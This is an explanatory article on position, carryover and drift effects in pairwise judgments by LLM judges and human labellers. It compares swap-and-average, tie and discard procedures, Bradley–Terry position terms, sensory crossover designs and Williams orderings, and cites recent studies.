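The judgments collected for *DIAL* could provide a better test, because a researcher could add Glickman's average-strength term to the model for each judge. However, *DIAL* scores each chatbot, not each response, and a strong chatbot sometimes writes a poor answer. A new experiment could avoid this by using pairs of equally good responses at several levels of quality, all from the same kind of task. Distinguishing a 40% chance of choosing the first response from a 50% chance would take about 390 independent judgments at each level.

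Whether the order effect depends on response quality matters most when the order is unbalanced and a developer relies on β to correct for it. Responses usually improve during training, so if the effect does depend on quality, a β estimated from early, weaker responses could be too small for later ones or even have the wrong sign.

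## What does showing each pair in both orders fix?

Showing each pair in both orders removes a judge's overall lean towards a position, but it makes the judge's real preferences look weaker than they are. This effect is small when the lean is mild, but it can hide most of the preferences of a judge that nearly always picks the same position. The results also depend on how the developer handles pairs where the two verdicts disagree.

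### Four procedures compared

The cheapest procedure is to judge each pair once, in a random order. The alternatives judge each pair in both orders and treat disagreements differently. Swap-and-average gives each response the average of its two results, so a response that wins once gets half a win. A developer can also record a disagreement as a tie, or discard the pair. (With three or more responses, two orders no longer put every response in every position.)

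Suppose response A scores 0.5 higher than response B, and the position term β is 1. A's log-odds of winning are 1.5 when it is shown first and −0.5 when it is shown second, so it wins 82% and 38% of the time, respectively. The average is 60%, compared with 62% for a judge with no position effect.

If the judge's verdicts in the two orders are independent, it picks A both times in 31% of cases (0.82 × 0.38) and B both times in 11% (0.18 × 0.62). The verdicts disagree in the other 58%.

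| Procedure | A wins | B wins | Verdicts disagree | A's share of the wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, judged once | 60% | 40% | – | 60% |
| Both orders, averaged | 31% | 11% | 58%, half a win each | 60% |
| Both orders, disagreement is a tie | 31% | 11% | 58%, tie | 60% if a tie is half a win |
| Both orders, disagreement discarded | 31% | 11% | 58%, discarded | 73% |

Randomizing the order removes the position effect on average, so it gives the same 60% as swap-and-average with half as many judgments. A developer could use the other half to judge twice as many pairs once each. Compared with that, swap-and-average in this example has about a fifth less random variance if the judge decides afresh each time, but about 8% more if the judge forms a fixed impression of each pair and only the impressions vary. LLM judges tend to repeat their verdicts, so a developer who only wants to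 rank two models may do better to judge new pairs. Judging both orders is more useful when each pair's label matters or when the developer wants to measure the position effect.

Recording disagreements as ties is the same as averaging if each tie counts as half a win, but it can give very different results if a tie counts as a separate answer. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested this rule with five LLM judges on 400 MT-Bench comparisons, and counted a tie as correct only if the human label was also a tie. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels 4.7 percentage points more often, but the gain was not significant after a correction for testing many combinations. The other four judges showed no significant change.

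On a benchmark where one response is always better, this scoring counts every tie as an error. The judge in the example would be right 60% of the time if it saw each pair once, in random order, but only 31% of the time under the tie rule. Its preferences are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from the scoring.

### What discarding keeps

Discarding disagreements makes the judge look more accurate, because 73% of the remaining verdicts favour the better response. This improvement comes from requiring two matching verdicts. The odds of two verdicts for A against two for B are

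$$e^{0.5+1}\times e^{0.5-1}=e^{1}$$

The position term cancels, so a judge with no position effect would also be right on 73% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, but it would do so on 53% of all pairs instead of 42%. Because of the cancellation, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pairs with matching verdicts would estimate a gap of 1, twice the true gap.

These figures assume that the two verdicts are independent. If the judge instead forms one impression of the pair and uses it in both orders, 56% of pairs remain and 67% of the verdicts on those pairs are right.

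Discarding inconsistent pairs also selects for easy ones. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a gap of 0.5 and the other half a gap of 3. If the verdicts are independent, the judge agrees with itself on 42% of the close pairs and 87% of the wide ones, so wide pairs make up two-thirds of those that remain. Filtering a test set this way makes judges look better than they would on the original pairs, and filtering a training set removes many of the close comparisons that developers most need help with.

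Discarding pairs on which a judge's two verdicts disagree can remove much of the data. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen 3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B, so less than a quarter of Llama's pairs would remain.

### Why averaging weakens preferences

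In the example, coming first raises A's chance of winning from 62% to 82%, a gain of 20 points. Coming second lowers it to 38%, a loss of 24 points. The loss is larger because A was already ahead and had less room to gain. Averaging the two orders gives 60%, slightly below the 62% A would have without a position effect.

In September 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out the size of this distortion. They give each judge a sensitivity, γ, which is the amount by which one point of quality changes the judge's log-odds. Write *F* for the Bradley–Terry curve, so that $F(y)=1/(1+e^{-y})$. For a response that is better by *x*, the average chance of winning over the two orders is

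$$m(x)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[F(\gamma x+\beta)+F(\gamma x-\beta)\right]$$

Let *P* be the judge's chance of choosing the first of two equally good responses, so that $P=F(\beta)$. The slope of the curve at any point is *F*(1 − *F*). When *x* is zero, both terms in the brackets therefore rise at the rate γ*P*(1 − *P*), and so does their average. A judge with no position effect and a sensitivity of *g* would rise at the rate *g*/4. A model that ignores position matches the two rates by setting

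$$g=4P(1-P)\,\gamma=(1-D^2)\,\gamma$$

because *D*, the net first-position preference, equals 2*P* − 1. The fitted sensitivity is too low by a factor of 1 − *D*², and collecting more judgments doesn't help.

| Chance of choosing the first of two equal responses | D | Sensitivity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 96% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 84% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

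The judge in the worked example has a *D* of 0.46 and keeps 79% of its sensitivity, so the true gap of 0.5 looks like 0.40. Randomizing the order has the same effect if the model leaves out position, because the average chance of winning is the same.

Uneven ordering can make the distortion worse. Liu and colleagues calculate that if the better response comes first in only 40% of comparisons, a judge with β at 1 and a true sensitivity of 1 appears to have a sensitivity of 0.53. With balanced ordering, the apparent sensitivity would be about 0.8.

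The factor of 1 − *D*² is exact only for equally good responses, and wider gaps shrink proportionally less. With β at 4, averaging turns a gap of 1 into 0.08 and a gap of 2 into 0.23. If A is ahead of B by 1 and B is ahead of C by 1, no set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit all three averaged results, because the gap between A and C would have to equal the sum of the other two. *DIAL* proves that this mismatch is almost unavoidable when a judge with a position effect compares each pair among three items. The mismatch is usually small when the position effect is mild. With β at 1, the same gaps become 0.80 and 1.67, so the second is only slightly more than twice the first.

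*DIAL* also proves that, if the model is right, A's average chance of winning across the two orders is above 50% exactly when A is better. Swap-and-average is therefore usually good enough for picking winners with one judge. The distortion matters more when a developer uses the size of a preference, as in reward-model training, or compares judges with different position effects.

### Tests on real judges

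Liu and colleagues tested the 1 − *D*² prediction on 18 LLM judges, using a public dataset of 990 questions, each answered by a different pair of chatbots. They estimated each judge's lean and the chatbots' scores from 594 questions. On 198 others, they fitted the judge's sensitivity twice, first without a position term and then with one. For the 15 judges with usable results, the first sensitivity divided by the second was on average 1.03 times the predicted ratio, and the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios had a correlation of 0.99. Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the position term was included.

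This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sensitivities come from the same verdicts. If the order is balanced and the gaps are small, their ratio must be close to 1 − *D*² whatever the verdicts are. The test shows that the approximation works for gaps of a realistic size, but not that the higher sensitivity is the true one.

With swap-and-average on the same dataset, the typical judge kept 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity, but Llama 4 Scout kept only 54%. Two of the three judges without usable results had a sensitivity of zero even after the adjustment. One of these, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, picked the first response more than 99% of the time on pairs it saw in both orders, so its choices revealed too little about its preferences for a position term to recover them.

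Adding a position term also reduced the error in predicting judges' verdicts on new questions, measured as log loss, by 14% to 23% on four datasets. Much of this gain may come from predicting that a judge will choose the answer in the position it usually favours.

Human votes are a better test, because a judge's position effect shouldn't help predict them. Liu and colleagues combined verdicts from 20 LLM judges on MT-Bench to rank six chatbots. Their statistical model ranked Claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second when it ignored position. Adding a position term reversed the two, and the new ranking matched one based on 1,689 human votes. The adjusted scores also predicted the human votes better, with about 1.5% less log loss. The evidence is encouraging but modest, since the rankings differed only in the order of the top two.

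Including position in the model can change a ranking based on several judges, because the model gives more influence to judges with higher sensitivity. A developer who drops the least sensitive judges without accounting for position may drop the wrong ones. When Liu and colleagues included position, the three lowest-ranked judges changed on three of the four datasets. On one of those datasets, Mixtral 8x7B rose from 19th to 15th out of 20 judges.

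Still, a strong lean is a good reason to prefer another judge, because the position term corrects the size of the estimate but doesn't remove its uncertainty. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, the information in each verdict is multiplied by the same factor of 1 − *D*². A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time therefore needs about 2.8 times as many judgments as an unbiased judge with the same true sensitivity.

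### Averaging log-odds instead

Some judges give a probability for each response instead of only a verdict. A developer can then average the log-odds from the two orders, which avoids the shrinkage. In the example, the average of 1.5 and −0.5 is 0.5, the true gap. *DIAL* shows that this works for any gap and any constant β.

It also works for Hellström's sensation-weighting model, in which the order effect depends on the quality of the pair. When the two orders are averaged, the reference level and the response bias cancel, leaving

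$$\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\,(A-B)$$

The average of the log-odds from the two orders is the difference in quality times the average of the two weights. A developer who uses this average doesn't have to decide whether one β fits every pair.

Showing each pair in both orders suits typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight of them in October 2026. All eight changed verdicts more often when the answers swapped places than when the same prompt was repeated. The swap hardly changed the verdicts of LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The typed decision models were 37 times cheaper, so using one in both orders would still cost about an eighteenth as much as a single LLM verdict.

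Despite that result, current LLM judges may still need to see each pair in both orders. Each pair consisted of a preferred and a rejected response from an existing dataset, and judges may flip more often when the responses are closer in quality. Averaging log-odds is also very sensitive to extreme probabilities. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, so an overconfident judgment in one order can dominate the average.

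Graded verdicts allow a similar calculation. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) converts five possible answers into numbers, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". Suppose a judge says "A much better" (+2) and then, after the responses swap places, "A slightly better" (+1). Half the difference between the numbers, 0.5, measures the preference for the response originally in position A. Half the sum, 1.5, measures the lean towards position A itself.

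This calculation assumes equal steps between answers, and it can go wrong at the ends of the scale. A judge with a preference of 1 and a lean of 2 should answer +3 in the first order and +1 in the second. Since +3 isn't available, it would answer +2, and the estimated preference would be 0.5 instead of 1. The limited scale shrinks the estimated preference much as averaging probabilities does.

### When can a position term be estimated?

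A developer who stored only the verdicts and the display order can avoid the shrinkage by adding β to the Bradley–Terry model, if the data can separate the effect of position from that of quality.

The simplest way to estimate β is to show some pairs in both orders and take half the difference between A's two log-odds, which in the example is 1.

*DIAL* proves that β can sometimes be estimated even when no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares three chatbots and always sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The log-odds that the first chatbot wins are

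$$s_A-s_B+\beta,\qquad s_B-s_C+\beta,\qquad s_C-s_A+\beta$$

Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves 3β. If the first chatbot wins 71%, 71% and 35% of the time, the log-odds are 0.9, 0.9 and −0.6. They add up to 1.2, so β is 0.4.

The general condition for identifying β is that a chain of comparisons connects all the items and at least one closed loop of comparisons has an unbalanced order. Each step around a loop counts as +1 if the item at the start of the step came first and −1 if it came second, and the loop is unbalanced if the total is not zero. A loop with an odd number of comparisons is always unbalanced, because an odd number of +1s and −1s can't sum to zero.

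The condition fails if a developer compares new chatbots only with old ones and always shows the new one first. Every loop then alternates between new and old, so its total is zero. Adding 1 to every new chatbot's score would have the same effect on the results as adding 1 to β, so no amount of data could distinguish the two. The condition also fails if every candidate faces the same opponent in a fixed order, because the comparisons don't form any loops.

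Loops also help only when the same items recur. Benchmarks usually give each chatbot one score for all its answers, so comparisons that share a chatbot can be linked. Training datasets often have two new responses for every prompt, and those may never appear in another pair. In that case, showing a random sample of pairs in both orders is the safest way to estimate β. It also avoids assuming that a chatbot is equally good on every prompt.

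Even a suitable design may not give a usable estimate of β. If a judge picks the first response every time, the best-fitting β is infinite. Liu and colleagues use a statistical correction that keeps the estimate finite, but the correction provides no information about the quality of the responses.

Only a few pairs may need to be shown in both orders if the analysis accounts for position. *DIAL* tested this using judgments from the five most order-sensitive of 21 LLM judges, which together had made more than 410,000 judgments. It kept all the judgments in one order but only 5% of those in the other. Methods that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while versions with a position term remained stable. On Chatbot Arena, the method kept working even with all the swapped copies removed, because the 20 chatbots formed enough loops of comparisons.

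A project could therefore judge most pairs once, in random order, and only a small sample in both orders. This requires nearly 50% fewer judgments than judging every pair in both orders. The sample should cover each type of task, since the effect of position on a judge can vary between tasks.

### Can swapping hide a real preference?

One objection to swap-and-average is that it hides real preferences along with the position effect. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Who Judges Matters*, which measured whether LLM judges favour responses from their own model family. For each of 194 prompts, judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared responses from all four families. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments in total.

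The winner changed with the order on 55.4% of pairs, more than the 50% that random choices would produce on average. When Awuni and colleagues gave each response half a win on those pairs, a family's responses received an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. When they kept only pairs with the same winner in both orders, the difference rose to 21.1 points.

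The objection is correct that 6.7 points understates the judges' preference for their own family, but 21.1 is not the corrected figure. In the worked example, A's lead over an even split is 12 points without a position effect. Averaging the two orders reduces it to 10, while discarding the pairs whose verdict changes with the order raises it to 23. Discarding those pairs therefore exaggerates a preference even if every pair is equally difficult.

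The judges also differed greatly in how often they reversed, from 42% of pairs for Qwen to 79% for Gemma, so Qwen contributed many more of the consistent pairs. If reversals had weakened every judge's preference equally, the figure for the consistent pairs would have been about 15 points (6.7 divided by 0.446). Awuni and colleagues therefore report the 21.1 points only as a check on how much the result depends on the method.

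The 6.7 points are still a fair estimate of how much family preference affects an evaluation that uses swap-and-average, but a poor estimate of how strongly these judges would favour their own family if order had no effect.

Averaging can also make two judges seem to have different preferences when they mainly differ in how sensitive they are to order. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which language models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time, about 20 percentage points less often than other models chose them, which made it seem biased against its own writing.

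But order decided 72% of Llama's choices on these products and 26% of the other models'. Among products where the choice was the same in both orders, Llama chose its own description 83% of the time, about 2 points more often than the other models did. Llama's apparent dislike of its own descriptions came almost entirely from the position effect.

Across 27 sets of choices, removing the items where order decided the winner changed the share of wins for model-written text by 14.5 points on average and by up to 42. The remaining items are a selected group, so Żatuchin recommends keeping all the items, recording the position in every trial, and including it in the statistical model.

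## Does judging one item change the judgment of the next?

Yes, but the effect is usually small in people. In taste tests, the previous sample tends to matter much less than real differences between products. Labellers lean slightly towards or away from their last answer, depending on the task. An earlier item can affect an LLM judge only if the item or the verdict on it is in the prompt, but then the effect can be large.

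### Carryover in tasting

A food sample can affect how the next one is judged in several ways. Some of its flavour may still be in the mouth. The tongue may have adapted, so a moderately sweet drink tastes less sweet after a very sweet one. The taster may also compare the new sample with the last. Sensory scientists call the effect contrast if the comparison makes the two seem more different, and convergence or assimilation if it makes them seem more alike. Of these causes, only comparison has an obvious counterpart in reading.

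The first sample is a special case, because nothing comes before it and the taster is still getting used to the task. Hwang, Polkinghorne and colleagues (2008), in *Demographic and design effects on beef sensory scores*, cite a cheese study in which the largest order effect was the difference between the first sample and the rest. The first sample often gets the highest score, but not always. In *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, an almond drink scored highest when people tasted it last, though only in one of two test settings. *Example food* concludes that testers can't eliminate first-sample effects, so each product should appear equally often in each position.

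### The crossover model

In a crossover design, each person tries every item, and different people try them in different orders. The standard model adds up the influences on each score:

$$y = \mu + a_i + p_j + t_k + c_m + e$$

Here *y* is the score that assessor *i* gives to item *k* in position *j*, immediately after item *m*. The overall average is μ, and $a_i$ is the assessor's tendency to score high or low. The effect of position is $p_j$, the effect of the item is $t_k$, the carryover from the preceding item is $c_m$, and *e* is random error. The first item has no carryover term, so any first-sample effect appears in $p_1$.

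With three or more items, a researcher can separate carryover from position by comparing an item's scores in the same position after different preceding items. Williams designs balance both position and the preceding item. *Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) tabulates these designs for 4 to 16 samples.

Torrico, Jirangrat and colleagues (2018), in *Novel Modelling Approaches to Characterize and Quantify Carryover Effects on Sensory Acceptability*, applied this model to 540 people's ratings of three grape juices. A different group of 90 people tasted the juices in each of the six possible orders. On a nine-point scale, overall liking averaged 7.40 for the good juice, 6.37 for the medium one and 3.74 for the poor one.

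The carryover effects on overall liking ranged from −0.09 to +0.07 points, and none was significant. Changing which juice came before another would therefore move the second juice's score by at most 0.16 points, while the two best juices differed by 1.03 points. The standard errors were 0.09, so the true effects could be somewhat larger. The tasters had water and crackers and could taste a juice again, which may have reduced carryover.

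Torrico and colleagues found significant carryover only for liking of the juices' colour, and only in one of three models. In that model, each juice's carryover is proportional to its own effect, with an estimated ratio of −0.16. At that ratio, the poor juice should raise the next juice's colour score by nearly 0.4 points. The estimate from the less restrictive model was only 0.05, with a standard error of 0.08, so the significant result is doubtful. The printed formula multiplies the ratio by the effect of the current juice instead of the previous one, which may explain why the two estimates differ.

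Hwang and colleagues found more carryover in beef. In their study, 720 Korean and 540 Australian consumers ate a starter sample and then six more, which they scored on 100-point scales. For juiciness and flavour, each extra point for the previous sample was associated with 0.02 to 0.12 extra points for the next, so a previous score 20 points higher would correspond to a next score 0.4 to 2.4 points higher. Position often had a larger effect, shifting scores by 5 to 10 points over the six samples. But the design was nearly balanced, so adjusting for order, carryover and the consumers' backgrounds barely changed the results, and the correlations between raw and adjusted scores were 0.93 to 0.99.

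Torrico and colleagues estimated the effect of the previous juice, which the experimenters chose, whereas Hwang and colleagues estimated the effect of the score the taster gave the previous sample. A generous taster gives high scores to both samples, which can look like carryover if the statistical model doesn't fully account for generosity. Studies of labellers often have the same problem because they usually estimate the effect of the labeller's previous answer.

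### How a labeller's last answer affects the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed public datasets to test whether workers' answers depended on their previous answers. For tasks with two possible answers, they predicted each answer from the worker's previous answer, the expert answer to the current item and the worker's general tendency to answer "true". If workers judged each item independently, the previous answer would not improve the prediction.

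In one of these tasks, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, they judged which of two events happened first. In both, they tended to switch answers from one item to the next. A worker with a 50% chance of answering "true" after answering "false" would have a chance of about 45% after answering "true" on the sentence task, and about 38% on the event task. These figures exclude workers who gave every item the same answer. The workers may have expected a mix of answers and felt that a change was due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. A contrast effect would produce the same pattern.

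Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite tendency. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on average when it followed a low-rated one than when it followed a high-rated one. After adjusting for quality, the link between successive scores was weak among good workers, and it weakened by about two-thirds between the first and last third of a 100-sentence batch. Mathur and colleagues suggest that workers were learning how to use the scale. Fatigue would more likely strengthen the effect over time.

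All the workers on a batch saw its translations in the same order, so averaging more workers' scores did not remove the effect. Even with 15 workers per translation, the gap was 0.12 standard deviations. The fixed order also makes the gap harder to interpret, because some of the translations that followed bad ones may have been worse by chance. Giving each worker a different random order would solve both problems.

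None of these tasks involved choosing between chatbot responses. If labellers tend to switch between "A" and "B", random placement would stop this habit from favouring either response on average. The habit would still decide some close calls, which would add noise to individual labels.

### Drift and fatigue

A labeller's standards can also change over a session or a project, which researchers call drift. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, had 908 people label batches of 50 tweets. Labellers were 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last tweet in a batch hateful than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive. Beck and colleagues suggest that fatigue or boredom may be responsible.

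This evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels imply. All 15 people who labelled a batch saw the tweets in the same order, so the same decline would appear if the later tweets happened to be milder. The statistical test treated all 44,550 labels as independent, although they covered only 3,000 tweets.

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, report a much larger change. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral, or with one of two rarer labels. Their agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the last. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which the researchers interpret as a sign of inattentive labelling.

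But random ordering alone would produce runs of about 1.6, given how common each label was in the final dataset, so the later runs are barely longer than expected by chance. Agreement also fell as the time between labels grew, from 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other to 0.80 when they were up to an hour apart and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. People's standards are unlikely to change much in a few minutes. The students were supposed to work independently, but some may have worked side by side and discussed the answers, which would explain the near-perfect agreement.

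Hidden repeats are a better test of drift because the item stays the same. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label phrases in research papers and showed each of them 80 items a second time. One annotator gave the same label on 61 of the repeats and the other on 67, and few labels changed to or from "annoying". One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days, but stayed flat within each batch. This looks more like the annotator changed standards between days than gradually tired.

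*Cascading Biases* (2022) also found little sign of fatigue. The number of items annotators had completed barely correlated with shortcuts such as spending very little time on an item, with average correlations between −0.09 and 0.02. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), however, one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones.

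### The rater-state hypothesis

Some labellers spend hours reading about abuse, violence or self-harm. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained distress could change which responses labellers prefer, for example by making them favour immediate emotional validation. The paper includes a mathematical model of this hypothesis and a plan for testing both, but no measurements of labellers.

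Under this model, more labels might not help. If distress affects the people who provide 20% of the labels and makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, the overall preference for that response rises by 3 percentage points (0.20 × 0.15), however many labels the developer collects.

Shared working conditions could also make labellers less independent. If labellers work in groups of *n* and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand labellers would provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. This makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change the 3-point shift.

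All of these inputs are illustrative. Most of the evidence of distress comes from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on people who rank chatbot responses. Their most direct prediction is that labellers prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing content. Testing it would require each labeller's work history, which AI companies rarely release.

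### Batches in one prompt

If a developer sends each pair to an LLM judge in a separate call, the judge has no access to earlier pairs, so carryover between pairs is impossible. This is an advantage over human labellers, who can't choose to forget the previous pair. But a developer may put many items in one prompt to save tokens or to let the judge compare them all against the same standard, and earlier items can then affect later judgments.

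Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, tested this kind of batch. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals, one after another, in 200 shuffled batches, for a total of 6,000 decisions per judge. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two judges showed a similar pattern. All three leaned toward switching, as the human workers did in the two-answer tasks.

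Some of Gemini's 6.4-point gap could arise without carryover. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after an acceptance there is one fewer good proposal left. A judge that always accepted the same 21 proposals would accept 72.4% after a rejection (21 of the other 29) and 69.0% after an acceptance (20 of 29). This mechanism can produce a gap of at most 3.4 points, and the 95% interval for Gemini's gap (3.9 to 8.9 points) lies above that.

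Li and Ding's model accounts for this by giving each proposal its own quality. In its simplest form, which they used for Gemini,

$$\text{log-odds of acceptance} = \theta_v + c\,Y_{j-1} + f\,F_j + u_t$$

The quality of proposal *v* is $\theta_v$. $Y_{j-1}$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 otherwise, so *c* is the carryover from an acceptance. $F_j$ is 1 for the first proposal in a batch and 0 for the rest, so *f* is the first-item effect. The last term, $u_t$, is how lenient the judge happened to be in batch *t*. This is a Markov model because each decision depends on the recent past. For the other two judges, the model also includes the two decisions before the previous one.

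The estimated carryover was −0.53 for Gemini and −1.06 for Claude Haiku. If a proposal had a 70% chance of acceptance after a rejection, its chance after an acceptance would be 58% for Gemini and 45% for Claude Haiku. These effects are larger than the raw gap partly because the judges' leniency varied between batches. Acceptances cluster in lenient batches, which hides some of the tendency to switch.

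The first-item effect was −0.53 for Gemini and +1.88 for Claude Haiku. For a batch of six equally good proposals, the fitted models predict that Claude Haiku would accept the first 91% of the time and the second only 42%, because the second nearly always follows an acceptance. They predict that Gemini would accept the first 66% of the time and each of the others about 69%.

Li and Ding then collected 100 new batches, and 34 of the 36 rates they checked fell within the model's 95% prediction intervals. These checks covered how often one decision followed another, but not whether the quality of the previous proposal also matters, as it would in ordinary contrast. In the model, accepting an excellent proposal has the same effect on the next decision as accepting a barely adequate one.

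### Finding the best item and comparing groups

A common way to deal with order is to shuffle the batches and average each item's results. Li and Ding prove that, under their model, this finds the best item if there are enough batches and its lead over the others is not too small. Shuffling puts every item in a similar mix of contexts. A better item is more likely to be accepted in each context, so its average is also higher.

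Comparing two groups of items is harder, because acceptance rates don't rise in a straight line with quality. Suppose group A has one proposal of quality 0 and one of quality 4, while both proposals in group B have quality 2. Without order effects, the acceptance rates in group A are 50% and 98%, which average 74%, while both proposals in group B have a rate of 88%. The groups have the same average quality, but group A has a lower average acceptance rate because a rate can't go above 100%, so its excellent proposal raises the average only a little.

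More data makes this mistake look more certain. In one of Li and Ding's simulations, two groups of 15 items had the same average quality, but quality varied much more in one group. After 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher average acceptance rate 98% of the time, and the difference was wrongly judged significant 55% of the time. Estimating each item's quality with the model kept the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%.

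Carryover doesn't cause this problem, because the two-group example has none and separate calls would give the same result. Whether it is a mistake depends on the question. A developer who wants to know which system produces more acceptable answers should compare acceptance rates, and group B is better by that standard. The model-based estimate is preferable only if the goal is to compare average quality on the log-odds scale.

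Li and Ding also compared two statistical methods for finding related terms in research papers. The judges saw 30 pairs of terms in 160 shuffled batches and decided whether each pair was meaningful. An earlier human evaluation had favoured one of the methods.

| Judge | Comparing acceptance rates | Comparing model estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with the human evaluation | Agrees |
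| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inconclusive | Agrees |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Significantly favours the other method | Inconclusive |

The model did better here, but this is only one example. The human evaluation also came from an earlier paper, led by Li, that introduced the winning method. Gemini gave the same answer every time for 60% of the pairs, so the model's estimates for Gemini depend partly on the statistical correction that keeps them finite.

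### Earlier scores left in the prompt

An LLM judge's prompt can also include an earlier verdict on the same piece of work, for example when a system revises an answer until it passes. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested this with 20 fixed answers and eight judges in 192,000 attempted calls. Some prompts contained only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. Others also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. That score was random but always below the pass mark of 4 out of 5.

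| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share passing (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.23 | −9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. All eight judges predate 2026, so newer ones may react differently.

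The previous score may not be responsible for the whole effect. For one story, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt only called the answer a revision, and to 4.36 when it also gave the attempt number and previous score. Changing the previous score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. For a summary, though, each extra point in the previous score raised the new one by about 0.27.

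A low score on an earlier draft can be a sensible reason to look more carefully at the next one, and nothing in the prompt indicated that the scores were random. But the earlier score's influence is a problem if the developer wants an independent second opinion. In another test, GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 business messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could.

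Telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict had mixed results. On 219 messages that the older model had classified correctly, adding a wrong label to the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76% to 68%. When the prompt included a warning to disregard the label, accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was there. On the summary, the same kind of warning left the drop in score about as large as before, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Removing the old score from the prompt is more reliable than asking the judge to ignore it.

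## In what order should several items be shown?

For an even number of items, a Williams design is usually the best choice. It takes no more orders than rotating the list and removes more of the effect of order. Plain random order is good enough when a project averages over many lists. Testers only need to choose among these methods when there are three or more items, because two items have just two orders. Four items have 24 orders and ten have over 3.6 million, so a tester has to pick a few.

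### Rotation and the Williams design

The simplest choice is rotation, which moves the first item to the end of the list each time. The table compares it with a Williams design for four items.

| Order | Rotation | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| First | A B C D | A B D C |
| Second | B C D A | B C A D |
| Third | C D A B | C D B A |
| Fourth | D A B C | D A C B |

Both are Latin squares, in which each item appears once in every row and every column, so each item takes each position once. But rotation keeps the same neighbours together. B comes directly after A in three of the four orders and never directly before it. In the Williams design, each of the 12 ordered pairs of neighbours appears once.

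Suppose A leaves an aftertaste that adds 1 point to the next item's score. Under rotation, B follows A in three of the four orders, so its average is 0.75 points too high, while C and D gain nothing. In the Williams design, B, C and D each follow A once, so each gains 0.25 points and the comparisons among them are unbiased. A still looks 0.25 points worse relative to the others than it should, because it never follows itself. Removing this bias requires a statistical model with a carryover term, such as the crossover model.

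To build a Williams design for an even number of items *K*, number the items from 0 to *K* − 1 and write the first order as a zigzag:

$$0,\ 1,\ K-1,\ 2,\ K-2,\ \ldots$$

Each later order is the previous one with 1 added to every number and *K* replaced by 0. For four items, the first order is 0, 1, 3, 2 (ABDC), and the second is 1, 2, 0, 3 (BCAD). For six items, the first order is ABFCED.

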